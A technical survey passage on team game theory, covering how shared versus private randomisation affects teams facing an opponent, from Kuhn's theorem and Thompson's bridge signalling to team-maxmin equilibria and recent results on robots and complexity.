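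Each member has perfect recall, so Kuhn's theorem applies to each one separately. Suppose both partners use normal-form strategies and draw their plans independently. We can replace player 1's strategy with its behavioural equivalent without changing the probability of any outcome, because the theorem holds whatever the other players do. We can then do the same for player 2.

The weights from Kuhn's formula show how a joint draw differs from separate draws. Let *W*₁(*z*) be the total weight of player 1's plans that allow outcome *z*, and *W*₂(*z*) the total weight of player 2's. If the partners draw separately, the team's factor in the probability of *z* is *W*₁(*z*) × *W*₂(*z*), and behavioural strategies can match both terms. If they draw a joint plan, the factor is the total weight of the joint plans in which both halves allow *z*. In the matching game with the shared coin, the plans that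 name A have total weight 1/2, as do the plans that name C, so the product for AC is 1/4, but the joint plan AC has weight 1/2.

A plan in the matching game is a single action, so a member's normal-form strategy is the same as their behavioural strategy. Poker plans are much longer, but the argument still applies.

Somebody who watched only one partner play the matching game many times couldn't tell whether the coin was shared. Player 1 picks A half the time and player 2 picks C half the time, whether or not the coin is shared. The difference appears only when we compare the two partners' choices.

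A single person can correlate choices at different information sets without a shared random signal, by remembering the earlier choice when making the later one. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem* (2020) assigns a separate agent to each of a player's decisions and shows that, if the player has perfect recall, the agents can draw their instructions independently and still reproduce any normal-form strategy.

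The same would be true of the teammates in the matching game if player 2 could see player 1's choice. Player 1 could toss a private coin, player 2 could answer A with C and B with D, and the team would guarantee 1. The equivalence therefore fails because player 2 has to choose without knowing what player 1 did, not merely because two people are making the decisions.

### What a member learns from the coin

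The shared coin helps the team because player 2's best choice depends partly on what player 1 does, and the coin determines player 1's action. This is so even though the coin carries no information about the opponent, who is just as likely to have picked left after heads as after tails.

Let *l* be the probability that the opponent picks left. If player 1 tosses a private fair coin, player 2 knows only that A and B are equally likely, so C is worth 2 × 1/2 × *l* = *l* and D is worth 1 − *l*. If the coin is shared and lands heads, player 2 knows that player 1 will pick A, so C is worth 2*l* and D is worth nothing. If it lands tails, D is worth 2(1 − *l*) and C is worth nothing. The plan therefore earns an average of *l* + (1 − *l*) = 1, whatever the opponent does.

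The coin has to stay secret from the opponent. An opponent who saw it would pick right on heads and left on tails, so the team would get nothing. The partners would then do better with private coins, which guarantee 1/2.

Because each partner knows the other's half of the plan, each also has a reason to keep to their own. After heads, player 1 expects player 2 to choose C, so switching to B would certainly score zero.

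Battigalli discusses a game in which a partner seems to have more reason to switch. Player 1 can take a sure payoff of 3 or enter a gamble, in which chance picks left or right with equal probability. Player 1 sees the result and can either stop with a payoff of 2 or let player 2, who hasn't seen it, guess the side. If player 2 guesses correctly, the team gets 5 for left or 6 for right, and otherwise nothing. The best plan is for player 1 to enter the gamble, stop after left and pass after right, and for player 2 to answer "right". The expected payoff is (2 + 6)/2 = 4.

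When chance picks left, player 1 might want to pass, because a correct answer would earn 5 instead of 2. But player 2 would take the pass to mean "right", as they agreed, and the team would get nothing. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had argued that a single forgetful person would abandon the plan and go for the 5. Battigalli replies that the person can't do so, because they have no way to tell their later self that the plan has changed. He finds this even clearer when a teammate makes the later decision.

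In the matching game, the coin helps the team as much as letting player 2 see player 1's move would. Farina and colleagues show that coordinated strategies let the team produce exactly the outcome probabilities it could produce if player 2 could see whether player 1 had picked A or B. Carminati and colleagues (2022) build the same idea into the rules of the game. They use "completely inflated" games, in which every member sees what their teammates do, to reflect that teammates have shared their strategies beforehand.

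A coin is a weaker substitute if player 1's choice depends on something that only player 1 has seen. Suppose player 1 in the matching game now sees the opponent's move, like Celli and Gatti's spy, while player 2 still sees nothing. Player 1 can then pick A after left and B after right. If player 2 could see that choice, player 2 could match it and the team would always get 2.

With only a shared coin, player 2 must pick C with the same probability *c* after left and after right. The team's expected payoff is at most 2*c* against left and at most 2(1 − *c*) against right, so it can't guarantee more than 1. Player 2 can achieve that with a private fair coin, so sharing the coin now adds nothing.

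Gimbert and colleagues say that a player has A-loss recall if everything the player forgets can be traced to an earlier action of their own. The coordinator in the original matching game has A-loss recall because it forgets only whether it chose A or B, and the coin made up for that. In the changed game, the coordinator also forgets whether the opponent picked left or right, and no coin tossed before the game can restore that information.

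## Private information and secret signalling between teammates

In the changed matching game, player 1 knew which side the opponent had picked, but player 2 couldn't see what player 1 did with that knowledge. Bridge partners do see each other's plays, so a defender can use one card to tell a partner something about the rest of the hand, but the declarer sees that card too.

### Signals at the Bridge table

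Gerald Thompson, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, took up this problem in 1953, the year of Kuhn's theorem. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Faculty Articles* (1954) lists three papers of his from that year, including *Bridge and Signaling* and *Signaling Strategies in n-Person Games*. Thompson (1958) summarised the theory in *Lectures on Game Theory, Markov Chains, and Related Topics*. He noted that bridge players use the order in which they lead or discard cards to show what else they hold, and must take care not to tell their opponents more than necessary.

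His main concept is the signalling information set. Let *U* be one of the team's information sets and *a* an action available there. *U* is a signalling information set if, after *a*, play can reach another of the team's information sets, *V*, and *V* also contains a position that doesn't come after *a* at *U*. Whoever moves at *V* then can't tell whether a teammate was at *U* and took *a*.

In three-card Kuhn poker, with players 2 and 3 as partners, one signalling information set is "player 2 holds the King and player 1 has checked". If player 2 bets, player 3 may have to respond while holding the Queen, without knowing whether player 2 holds the King or the Jack. Player 3's information set at that point is not a signalling one, because neither partner moves again in the hand.

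Thompson defined perfect recall as the absence of signalling information sets and showed that a team needs to randomise jointly only at signalling sets. The members meet before the game, use a chance device to choose their actions at these sets, and keep the result secret. At other information sets they randomise locally, with probabilities that may depend on that result. Thompson called this a composite strategy and stated that it gives the same equilibria as a random choice among complete joint plans, because once the team has fixed its signalling actions, its remaining decisions satisfy perfect recall and Kuhn's theorem applies to them.

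This makes the joint draw much smaller. In the poker game, only 9 of the partners' 24 information sets are signalling sets: player 2's first decision with each card, after a check or after a bet, and player 3's decision with each card after two checks. The partners therefore draw from 2⁹ = 512 combinations of signalling actions. Each combination needs its own probability and at most 15 local probabilities for the other sets, so 512 × 16 = 8,192 numbers are enough to describe any coordinated strategy, up to realisation equivalence. A direct description assigns a probability to each of 16,777,216 joint plans.

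Real Bridge restricts the secret part of this scheme. *Call it a signal victory* (Sports Illustrated, 1969) explains that players are entitled to know what signals their opponents use, so defenders who secretly drew a new convention before each deal would be withholding that information from the declarer. It also explains that a signal can help the declarer more than it helps the signaller's partner. In a match between a team of international stars and Omar Sharif's Bridge Circus, a signal in clubs helped a declarer make the contract.

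### One secret bit

Carminati and colleagues give a much smaller game with the same conflict. Chance picks a bit, 0 or 1, with equal probability, and shows it only to player 1. Player 1 then publicly announces a bit, which need not be the true one. Finally, player 2 and the opponent each guess the true bit without seeing the other's guess. The team gets +1 if player 2 is right and the opponent is wrong, and −1 otherwise. If the team wins with probability *w*, its expected payoff is 2*w* − 1.

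An honest announcement is useless to the team. Player 2 can always guess correctly, but so can the opponent, and the team always loses.

Suppose first that the partners randomise independently. After hearing an announcement, anyone who knows player 1's strategy can work out the probability *b* that the true bit is 1. Let *g* be the probability that player 2 guesses 1 after the same announcement. Player 2's randomisation has no connection with the true bit beyond the announcement itself, so the probabilities multiply:

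- if the opponent guesses 0, the team wins with probability *b* × *g*
- if the opponent guesses 1, the team wins with probability (1 − *b*) × (1 − *g*).

If *g* is at most 1 − *b*, the first product is at most *b*(1 − *b*). If *g* is at least 1 − *b*, the second product is at most *b*(1 − *b*). Either way, the opponent can make a guess that limits the team's chance of winning to at most *b*(1 − *b*), which is never more than 1/4. This holds after each announcement, so the team can't guarantee a payoff above 2 × 1/4 − 1 = −1/2. It can guarantee −1/2 if both partners toss private fair coins, one to choose the announcement and the other to choose the guess.

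The next table shows what happens if player 1 tells the truth with the same probability whichever bit chance picks, and player 2 responds as well as possible.

| Probability of a true announcement | Guaranteed chance of winning | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | −0.82 |
| 0.75 | 0.1875 | −0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

When player 1 tells the truth 90% of the time, player 2's best strategy is to believe the announcement only 10% of the time. This is because an opponent who believes the announcement will usually be right, and the team can then win only when the announcement is false. The partners do best if player 1 ignores the bit, even though knowing it is the team's only advantage over the opponent.

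### A coin that turns the announcement into a code

The partners can toss a fair coin before the game and hide the result from the opponent. On heads, player 1 tells the truth and player 2 follows the announcement. On tails, player 1 lies and player 2 assumes the opposite of the announcement.

| True bit | Coin | Announcement | Player 2's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Heads | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | Tails | 1 | 0 |
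| 1 | Heads | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Tails | 0 | 1 |

Player 2 is right in all four cases, which are equally likely. Each announcement appears in two of them, once with each true bit, so the opponent learns nothing from it and is wrong half the time. The team wins with probability 1/2 and its expected payoff is 0.

No other strategy guarantees the team more. The opponent can ignore the announcement and guess by tossing a fair coin, and will then be wrong half the time whatever the team does. Since the team wins only when the opponent is wrong, its chance of winning can't exceed 1/2. The same bound would apply if player 1 could tell player 2 the bit privately, so in this game the team does as well with the secret coin and the public announcement as it would with a private conversation.

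Cryptographers call this method the one-time pad, with the coin as the key. The coin gives no information about the bit, because the partners toss it before chance picks the bit. The announcement alone gives none either. Player 2 learns the bit by combining the announcement with the coin, which the opponent can't do.

In Thompson's terms, the game has two signalling information sets, one for each bit that player 1 might see. Player 1 has four possible plans for them: always announce 0, always announce 1, tell the truth, or lie. The coin determines which of the last two player 1 uses, and player 2 can then respond without further randomness.

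The game also shows that a coin can help with more than forgotten actions. At player 2's turn, the coordinator has forgotten a chance event. The same kind of forgetting made the coin useless in the changed matching game, but here the announcement can pass the information on, and the coin hides it from the opponent.

### Two partners with a secret each

An earlier game in *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing* (Tang, Tavafoghi and colleagues, 2021) uses the same trick, but with each teammate signalling to the other. Two teammates each privately see a value, −1 or 1, and make a public announcement. Each then guesses the other's value, while an opposing team guesses both. The first team earns 1 if both its members guess correctly, and another 1 if the opposing team fails.

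Before the game, each teammate draws a card marked "lie" or "tell the truth", and they tell each other what they drew. They can then decode each other's announcements perfectly. The opponents still find all four pairs of values equally likely, so they name the right pair only a quarter of the time. The team's expected reward is 1 + 3/4 = 1.75. The team can't do better than this, because the opponents can always guess at random.

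The partners need both cards. If they used one card for both announcements, they would either both tell the truth or both lie, so the announcements would match exactly when the values did. The opponents could then rule out two of the four pairs and guess correctly half the time, reducing the team's reward to 1.5.

In another example from Tang and colleagues, the teammates use the shared draw to hide information from the opposing team without passing any to each other. Each teammate again sees a private value and announces a value, which may be false. The team earns 1 if exactly one teammate tells the truth, and loses 1 for each private value the opposing team then guesses correctly.

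| How the team chooses who lies | Reward for one truth and one lie | Average loss to correct guesses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same member always lies | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Each member tosses a private fair coin | 1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| A shared secret coin picks the liar | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the opponents know which teammate is lying, they can decode both values. With the shared coin, each announcement taken alone is as likely to be false as true, so on average the opponents get one value right, the same as by guessing blindly. They do know that exactly one announcement is true, but this doesn't help them because each guess is scored separately. Tang and colleagues prove that the game has no equilibrium if the members of each team randomise independently.

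### When it pays to reveal a little

Partners who randomise separately do best in the secret-bit game by revealing nothing, but this depends on the secret having only two possible values. Suppose chance picks one of three numbers. If player 1's announcement is meaningless, player 2 can only guess at random, and the team wins with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. Player 1 can do better by announcing, at random, one of the two numbers that chance did not pick. The other two numbers are then equally likely, and if player 2 tosses a coin between them, the team wins with probability at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

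Separate randomisation can't guarantee the team a winning probability above 1/4, however many numbers there are. After a given announcement, let *b*ₖ be the probability that *k* is the true number and *g*ₖ the probability that player 2 guesses *k*, and let *s*ₖ be the square root of *b*ₖ*g*ₖ. Since *s*ₖ is at most the average of *b*ₖ and *g*ₖ, the *s*ₖ add up to at most 1. Let *s* be the largest *s*ₖ, and suppose the opponent guesses the corresponding number. The team then wins with probability equal to the sum of the other *s*ₖ². Each of these is at most *s* × *s*ₖ, and the other *s*ₖ add up to at most 1 − *s*, so the total is at most *s*(1 − *s*), which is at most 1/4.

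The team does much better if the partners share a secret. With *m* possible numbers, they draw a secret shift from 0 to *m* − 1 before the game. Player 1 adds the shift to the true number, wrapping round after the last one, and player 2 subtracts it. Player 2 is then always right, while the opponent is wrong with probability 1 − 1/*m*. With ten numbers, the team wins 90% of the time instead of 25%.

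Partial revelation also appears in a security example by Kartik, Nayyar and Mitra (2021), in *Common Information Belief based Dynamic Programs for Stochastic Zero-sum Games with Competing*. One of two sites is vulnerable, and only player 1 knows which. Player 1's only action is to send one of two signals, which both player 2 and the attacker see. Player 2 chooses a site to defend. The attacker can attack one site or both at once. Attacking both does little damage if player 2 is defending the vulnerable site. Attacking only the vulnerable site does heavy damage even if player 2 is defending it, but attacking only the other site leaves the attacker unable to attack for some time.

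Kartik and colleagues computed an approximately optimal strategy for partners who randomise independently. When the public information made the two sites equally likely to be vulnerable, player 1's signal depended strongly on which one actually was. When the public information already gave one site a 0.72 probability of being vulnerable, player 1's signal revealed almost nothing. A targeted attack is risky, so the team can let the attacker learn a little about which site is vulnerable, but beyond some point the attacker knows enough to take the risk.

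A secret shared coin would let player 1 tell player 2 exactly which site is vulnerable without the attacker understanding the signal. But all actions in this game are public, so if the same site stayed vulnerable, the attacker could find it by seeing where player 2 had gone.

The partners also have to agree on the coin in private. *Hidden-Role Games* (2023) explains why public communication doesn't help in a version of matching pennies, a game in which players try to choose the same side of a coin. Given everything said in public, the players' choices must be independent, so an opponent who has heard the conversation faces teammates who are each flipping a separate coin. Private communication does help in the same game.

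### The spy game

A secret coin can protect a message only if a teammate can send one. Celli and Gatti's spy cannot, because it has only one legal move. The general version of their game has *n* players: the opponent, the spy and *n* − 2 guessers. The opponent picks one of *m* actions, and only the spy sees which. Each guesser then picks one of the same *m* actions. The team gets 1 if every guesser matches the opponent, and 0 otherwise.

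**With communication during play, the value is 1.** The spy reports the opponent's action to a mediator, who tells every guesser to choose it.

**The value is 1/*m* when the team draws a joint plan before play.** The team can draw one of the *m* actions uniformly at random and have every guesser choose it. The guessers then always agree, and they match the opponent with probability 1/*m* whatever the opponent picks. No coordinated strategy guarantees more, because the opponent can also pick uniformly at random. Each guesser has only one information set, so a joint plan gives each of them a single fixed action. Against this opponent, the plan wins with probability 1/*m* if those actions are all the same, and never wins otherwise. A random mixture of plans can't win more often than the best plan in it.

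**With neither, the value is *m*²⁻ⁿ.** The team can guarantee this if each guesser chooses uniformly at random, because all *n* − 2 of them then match the opponent with probability (1/*m*)ⁿ⁻². To show that they can't guarantee more, let *q*ᵢ(*k*) be the probability that guesser *i* picks action *k*. Against *k*, the team wins with probability *P*(*k*), the product of *q*ᵢ(*k*) over all the guessers. The opponent can choose the *k* with the smallest *P*(*k*), which is at most the geometric mean of *P*(1), …, *P*(*m*), the *m*th root of their product. This mean equals the product, over all the guessers, of the geometric means of *q*ᵢ(1), …, *q*ᵢ(*m*). Each guesser's probabilities add up to 1, so their ordinary average is 1/*m*, and their geometric mean can't exceed it. The team's guarantee is therefore at most (1/*m*)ⁿ⁻².

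| Guessers | Opponent's actions | Communication during play | Joint plans | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 1/10 | 1/100 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 1/10 | 1/1,000 |

A single guesser gains nothing from joint plans because there is no teammate to agree with. In the ten-action game, each additional guesser divides the value without communication by ten but leaves the value with joint plans unchanged. This is because a shared draw ensures that the guessers agree, although it gives them no information about what the opponent picked.

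The spy would help the team more if it could choose between visible actions. Suppose the spy can raise one of *r* flags before the guessers choose, where *r* is at most *m*. Under any joint plan, each flag leads the guessers to one fixed set of choices, so the team can win against at most one of the opponent's actions per flag. If the opponent picks at random, the team therefore wins with probability at most *r*/*m*. The team can guarantee *r*/*m* by secretly drawing *r* of the *m* actions before the game and assigning a flag to each. In the ten-action game, two flags raise the value with joint plans from 1/10 to 2/10.

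With ten flags, the team always wins and no longer needs a coin. The spy can use a fixed public code, with one flag for each action, because the opponent has already moved and can't use the message.

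## Teams whose members must randomise separately, from team theory to 2026

A team with no opponent does not need to randomise, because nobody is trying to predict what its members will do. Economists began developing the theory of such teams in the 1950s, decades before anyone asked what a team loses when it faces an opponent and its members must randomise separately.

### Teams without an opponent

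Jacob Marschak introduced team theory and Roy Radner proved its main early results, according to *A topology for Team Policies and Existence of Optimal Team Policies* (2017). They studied organisations whose members know different things. As the economist Theodore Groves notes, the members share one goal, so the theory leaves out conflicts of interest.

*Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games* (2021) sets out the standard model. Chance picks a state of the world, *ξ*. Member *i* observes *y*ᵢ = *η*ᵢ(*ξ*), which may be only a small part of the state, and takes the action *u*ᵢ = *γ*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ), where *γ*ᵢ is the member's plan. The team's payoff depends on the state and on everybody's actions.

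If the members randomise independently and every strategy except member 1's is held fixed, the expected payoff is a weighted average of the team's payoffs from member 1's plans. An average can't exceed its largest term, so member 1 can always follow the best of these plans without lowering the team's payoff. Member 2 can then do the same, and so on, until nobody randomises and the team does at least as well as before. *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2014) proves a similar result for some teams whose members choose from a continuum of actions.

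A shared coin doesn't change this, because it only adds mixtures of strategies the team already had, as *The Quantum Advantage in Decentralized Control* (2022) shows.

Switching one member at a time preserves the quality of a good strategy, but it doesn't always turn a bad one into the best. When the two partners in the earlier example both went right, neither could improve the result by switching alone. Team theorists call such a strategy person-by-person optimal, and Radner studied how this property relates to optimality for the whole team.

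The argument also depends on the members being able to draw all their randomness before play. Suppose two members each receive a random bit and answer with a bit. They win if their answers differ when both received 1 and match otherwise. Any joint plan fails for at least one of the four pairs of inputs, so the team wins at most 3/4 of the time, with or without a shared coin. Members who share entangled quantum particles can win about 85% of the time. They still can't send each other messages, but no random draw of joint plans reproduces their answers. *The Quantum Advantage in Decentralized Control* shows that no-signalling correlations, a still more general class that also doesn't let members communicate, can beat the best joint plan.

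The switching argument fails when the team has an opponent. In the matching game, where the partners must agree with each other and guess the opponent's side, the team guarantees 1/2 if each partner flips a private fair coin. Against an opponent who picks each side half the time, player 1 could switch to "always A" without lowering the team's expected payoff. But the opponent would then always pick the other side, and the team would score nothing. The expected payoff against a fixed opponent strategy is linear in player 1's probabilities, but the guarantee is the minimum of several such linear functions, which can be highest when player 1 randomises.

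### The team-maxmin equilibrium

In *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, von Stengel and Koller (1997) asked what a team can achieve against an opponent in a one-shot game if the team's members can't correlate their choices. Let *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) be the members' independent strategies and *y* the opponent's strategy. A team-maxmin profile is an *x* that maximises the minimum, over all *y*, of the team's payoff *u*(*x*, *y*). A team-maxmin equilibrium (TME) is a Nash equilibrium in which the team plays such a profile.

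A team-maxmin profile always exists in a finite game because the team's guaranteed payoff varies continuously with the members' probabilities. It is less obvious that the profile is part of an equilibrium, since this requires an opponent strategy that is a best reply to the team and leaves no member with a profitable deviation.

Von Stengel and Koller used linear programming duality to prove that such a strategy exists. Iimura (2024), in *On the team-maxmin equilibria*, gives a proof that also covers many games with infinitely many actions. Let *x̂* be a team-maxmin profile that guarantees *v*. The proof uses an auxiliary game in which, in effect, a referee picks one team member at random and only that member may depart from *x̂*. The team's expected payoff is then an average of *n* terms, each involving only one member's departure. Because no term multiplies different members' departures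 together, the usual two-player minimax theorem applies.

The team can't guarantee more than *v* in the auxiliary game. Suppose some set of departures guaranteed *v* + *δ*, with *δ* positive. In the real game, each member could then depart with a small probability *ε* and otherwise follow *x̂*. Exactly one member would depart with probability of about *nε*, and two or more with probability of order *ε*². For some constant *C*, the team would get at least

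(1 − *nε*)*v* + *nε*(*v* + *δ*) − *Cε*² = *v* + *nεδ* − *Cε*²

against any opponent strategy. For small enough *ε* this is more than *v*, which contradicts the choice of *x̂* as the profile with the best guarantee.

By the minimax theorem, the opponent therefore has a strategy *ŷ* that limits the team to at most *v* in the auxiliary game. No member can gain by deviating alone against *ŷ*. The opponent can't gain either, because *x̂* guarantees the team *v*. So *x̂* and *ŷ* form a Nash equilibrium.

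Some of the opponent's best replies cannot serve as *ŷ*. When the partners in the matching game toss private fair coins, they average 1/2 whatever the opponent does, so every opponent strategy is a best reply. But if the opponent picks left more than half the time, player 1 gains by always playing A. The TME requires the opponent to pick each side equally often.

A TME is also the best Nash equilibrium for the team. In any Nash equilibrium, the opponent plays a best reply to the team's profile *x*, so the team gets exactly what *x* guarantees, and no profile guarantees more than *x̂*. The matching game has a much worse equilibrium, in which the partners always play AC and the opponent always picks right. The team scores 0, and neither partner can raise the score alone because AD and BC also score 0. Basilico and colleagues add in *Team–maxmin equilibrium* (2016) that the TME is unique except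 in degenerate games.

This argument works only if the team has a single opponent. Suppose instead that it faces two opponents who move separately. The team gets 0 if both go left, 1 if both go right and 2 if they differ, so it can guarantee only 0. But both opponents going right is an equilibrium that gives the team 1, because either opponent would raise the team's payoff to 2 by switching alone.

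### The minimax gap

A TME gives the payoff the team can guarantee when the opponent knows the team's probabilities. If the opponent in the matching game must instead commit first, and picks left with probability *l*, the partners can reply with AC, for an expected payoff of 2*l*, or with BD, for 2(1 − *l*). The larger of these is at least 1, and equals 1 when *l* = 1/2. The opponent therefore cannot hold the team below 1 by committing first, although the team can guarantee itself only 1/2.

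In a finite zero-sum game between two individuals, von Neumann's minimax theorem rules out a gap between the maxmin and minmax values. Farina (2021) proves in *Correlated strategies and team coordination* that such a gap can arise for a team-maxmin equilibrium (TME), and suggests using the word "equilibrium" with care here.

The gap arises because the independent strategies don't form a convex set. In the matching game, the coordinated strategies form a tetrahedron with corners AC, AD, BC and BD, and the independent ones form a curved surface inside it. All four corners lie on this surface, but the midpoint between AC and BD, which the team plays by sharing a fair coin, does not. The team needs that midpoint to protect itself against both left and right, because its best reply to left is AC and its best reply to right is BD.

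If the opponent commits to a strategy first, the team faces a fixed source of chance, as in team theory. One of its best replies is then a joint plan with no randomness, so a shared coin does not help. The opponent can therefore hold a team with private coins to the same payoff as a team with a shared coin. Coordinated strategies obey the minimax theorem, so this payoff is also the most that a team with a shared coin can guarantee. The minimax gap is therefore the amount that a secret shared coin would add to the team's guarantee. In the matching game, this amount is 1/2.

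### When the members have no secret to share

If teammates can agree on their strategies beforehand, it seems they could also toss a coin to choose a joint plan. Farina points out that they needn't even meet just before play. They can feed the reading of a shared clock into a random number generator and use the result to select the plan. The opponent can see the clock too, so the team has to keep part of the method secret.

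Sometimes a team can't share randomness. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sensors that can't coordinate their random choices after a network splits. It also describes components that engineers program together and then ship separately. The engineers could install the same secret number in each component, but an opponent who obtained one component could read it. A private coin tossed only when it is needed remains unpredictable even to somebody who knows the whole program. For Celli and Gatti's security agencies, the barrier is organisational rather than technical.

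Designers may also want to prevent team members from sharing randomness. Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026) note in *Dicey Games* that shared randomness can weaken privacy and open unintended channels of communication. In markets, limiting it can help prevent collusion.

Assuming that agents share a coin when they don't makes a system look safer than it is. In *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team*, Brice, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) found this assumption throughout the logics that computer scientists use to verify what a group of agents can achieve. In two cases, the definitions allowed for private randomisation, but the proofs, "perhaps inadvertently", treated the group as a single player.

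### Two robots at a sliding door

*Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* studies games that continue for many rounds until the team reaches a target or gets stuck. In its opening example, two robots must move an object past a sliding door. In each round, each robot pushes left or right while the opponent opens one side. If both robots push towards the open side, they win. If both push towards the closed side, the object doesn't move and they try again. If they push in different directions, the object breaks.

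With a shared secret coin, the robots always push in the same direction as each other and get through with probability 1/2 in each round. They never break the object, so they eventually win with probability 1.

With private fair coins, they win a given round with probability 1/4, break the object with probability 1/2 and otherwise try again. Their overall chance of winning is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3.

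No other private strategy does better. Brice and colleagues prove that if a team can guarantee a chance of success above some threshold, it can do so without memory, by using the same probabilities whenever it is in the same state. Under such a strategy, let *a* be the probability that both robots push left, and *b* the probability that both push right. If the door always opens on the left, their chance of winning is *a*/(1 − *b*), because the game continues only when both push right. If their choices are independent, √*a* + √*b* is at most 1. Suppose *a* is no larger than *b*, so √*a* is at most 1/2. Then 1 − *b* is at least 2√*a* − *a*, and the chance of winning is at most √*a*/(2 − √*a*), which is at most 1/3. If *b* is smaller, the opponent always opens the right side instead, and the same bound follows by symmetry.

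If a push fails but leaves the object whole, both robots learn that they made the same choice. This does not give them a secret shared coin, because the opponent knows which side was closed and so knows the result too.

### Two robots at a guarded door

*Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* describes a similar pair of robots whose chances of winning are very different. In each round, each robot either hides or tries to cross through a narrow door, and the opponent scans one of them. If both try to cross, they collide and the team loses. If only one tries to cross, the team wins if the opponent is scanning the other. If the opponent is scanning the robot that tries to cross, or if both robots hide, the team can try again.

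A shared coin that picks one robot to cross again gives success with probability 1. Without it, let each robot cross with probability *ε* in every round. Whichever robot the opponent scans, the round has three possible results:

- the team wins with probability *ε*(1 − *ε*), when only the unscanned robot crosses
- the team loses with probability *ε*², when both cross
- the game continues with probability 1 − *ε*.

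The overall chance of success is therefore

*ε*(1 − *ε*) / [*ε*(1 − *ε*) + *ε*²] = 1 − *ε*.

The robots can get as close to certain success as they like by choosing a small enough *ε*, but they never reach it, because nobody ever crosses when *ε* = 0. Game theorists call this limit-sure winning, as opposed to almost-sure winning, where one strategy succeeds with probability 1. A smaller *ε* also makes the game longer. It lasts 1/*ε* rounds on average, so a 99% chance of success takes an average of 100 rounds.

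The robots can wait because hiding is safe. From a position where both hide, winning takes one unlikely action and losing takes two, so losing becomes much rarer than winning as *ε* shrinks. At the sliding door, the robots must act together even to wait. Suppose each robot independently pushes left with probability 1 − *ε* and right with probability *ε*. If the opponent keeps the right side open, the robots win only when both take the unlikely action, and the object breaks when just one does. Their chance of success is *ε*/(2 − *ε*), which falls towards zero as *ε* shrinks.

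If the guarded-door game has only one round, the robots can't wait for a rare event. The team then wins with probability *ε*(1 − *ε*), which is at most 1/4, whereas a shared coin guarantees 1/2. With a deadline of several rounds, the robots do better than in one round but worse than with no deadline. Let *v* be the chance of success they can guarantee in the rounds after this one. If they cross with probability *ε* now, their chance is *ε*(1 − *ε*) + (1 − *ε*)*v*. The best choice is *ε* = (1 − *v*)/2, which gives *v* + (1 − *v*)²/4. We can compute the chance for any deadline by working backwards from *v* = 0 after the last round.

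| Rounds allowed | Private coins | Shared coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.96 | Almost 1 |

The robots should cross more often as the deadline approaches, with a probability of about 2% when 100 rounds remain and 50% in the last round. Even with 100 rounds, they fail about 4% of the time, whereas robots with a shared coin would need only five rounds to match that result.

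### How hard it is to tell whether the team can win

For teams with shared randomness, polynomial-time algorithms can decide whether the team can reach its target almost surely or limit-surely. Without it, both problems are NP-complete: a proposed solution can be checked quickly, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* proves this for almost-sure winning, and *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* proves it for limit-sure winning.

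The proof that these problems are hard turns a standard NP-complete problem into a game. The problem is to find a clique of *k* points in a network, meaning *k* points that are all directly linked to one another. Two teammates claim to know such a clique, with points numbered 1 to *k*. In each round, each teammate names a number and a point, and the opponent names two numbers. If the teammates' numbers don't match the opponent's, they all play again. If they do match, the team wins if its two points are directly linked or, when the two numbers are equal, if they are the same point. Otherwise it loses.

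If the network has a clique of *k* points, each teammate can pick a number at random and truthfully name the corresponding point, and they eventually win with probability 1. If there is no such clique, their chance of winning is at most 3/4. The test works because the teammates randomise separately, so each one's answers must fit every answer that the other might give. With a shared coin, they could draw both numbers together and name any two linked points, so a single link would be enough to win.

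Brice and colleagues describe each action by a rank, the power of *ε* in its probability, to show that a solution for limit-sure winning is quick to check. At the guarded door, hiding has rank 0 and crossing has rank 1. Ranks add when probabilities multiply, so winning in a given round has rank 1 and losing has rank 2. The team wins limit-surely if failure has a higher rank than success whatever the opponent does. The ranks are short enough to write down. The opponent may have exponentially many replies, but Brice and colleagues show that a single suitably chosen reply certifies the result for all of them.

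The problem is easier if the team wants to avoid danger for ever instead of reaching a target. A team that can get arbitrarily close to certainty of staying safe can also achieve that certainty, and a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a team can do so.

Finding the team's best probability of success is harder. Brice and colleagues show that deciding whether it exceeds a given threshold is in ∃ℝ, the class of problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Their exact method, which turns a game into one such system, could not solve even small games within ten minutes. An approximate method that improves its estimates step by step solved the largest games in their tests. For almost-sure winning, their program handled games with more than 97,000 transitions.

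### Coins that only some members share

Teams can share randomness in many ways between the extremes of private coins and one coin for the whole team. *Dicey Games* considers three teammates and an opponent who each say heads or tails at the same time. The team wins if all four agree. It can guarantee a winning probability of 1/8 with private coins, 1/4 if two teammates share a coin and the third tosses a private one, and 1/2 if all three share a coin.

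If each pair shares a source of randomness that the third member can't see, the team can use biased coins to do better than the earlier limit of 1/4, even though no single source reaches everybody. Each pair tosses a coin that lands tails with probability *α*, and each member says heads only if both of the coins they can see show heads.

All three members say heads if all three coins land heads, which has probability (1 − *α*)³. All three say tails if at least two coins land tails, because every member then sees at least one of them. This has probability 3*α*²(1 − *α*) + *α*³ = 3*α*² − 2*α*³. The opponent will choose whichever side is less likely, so the team makes the two probabilities equal. This gives the equation

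*α*³ − 3*α* + 1 = 0,

whose solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.347. The team then wins with probability 0.278.

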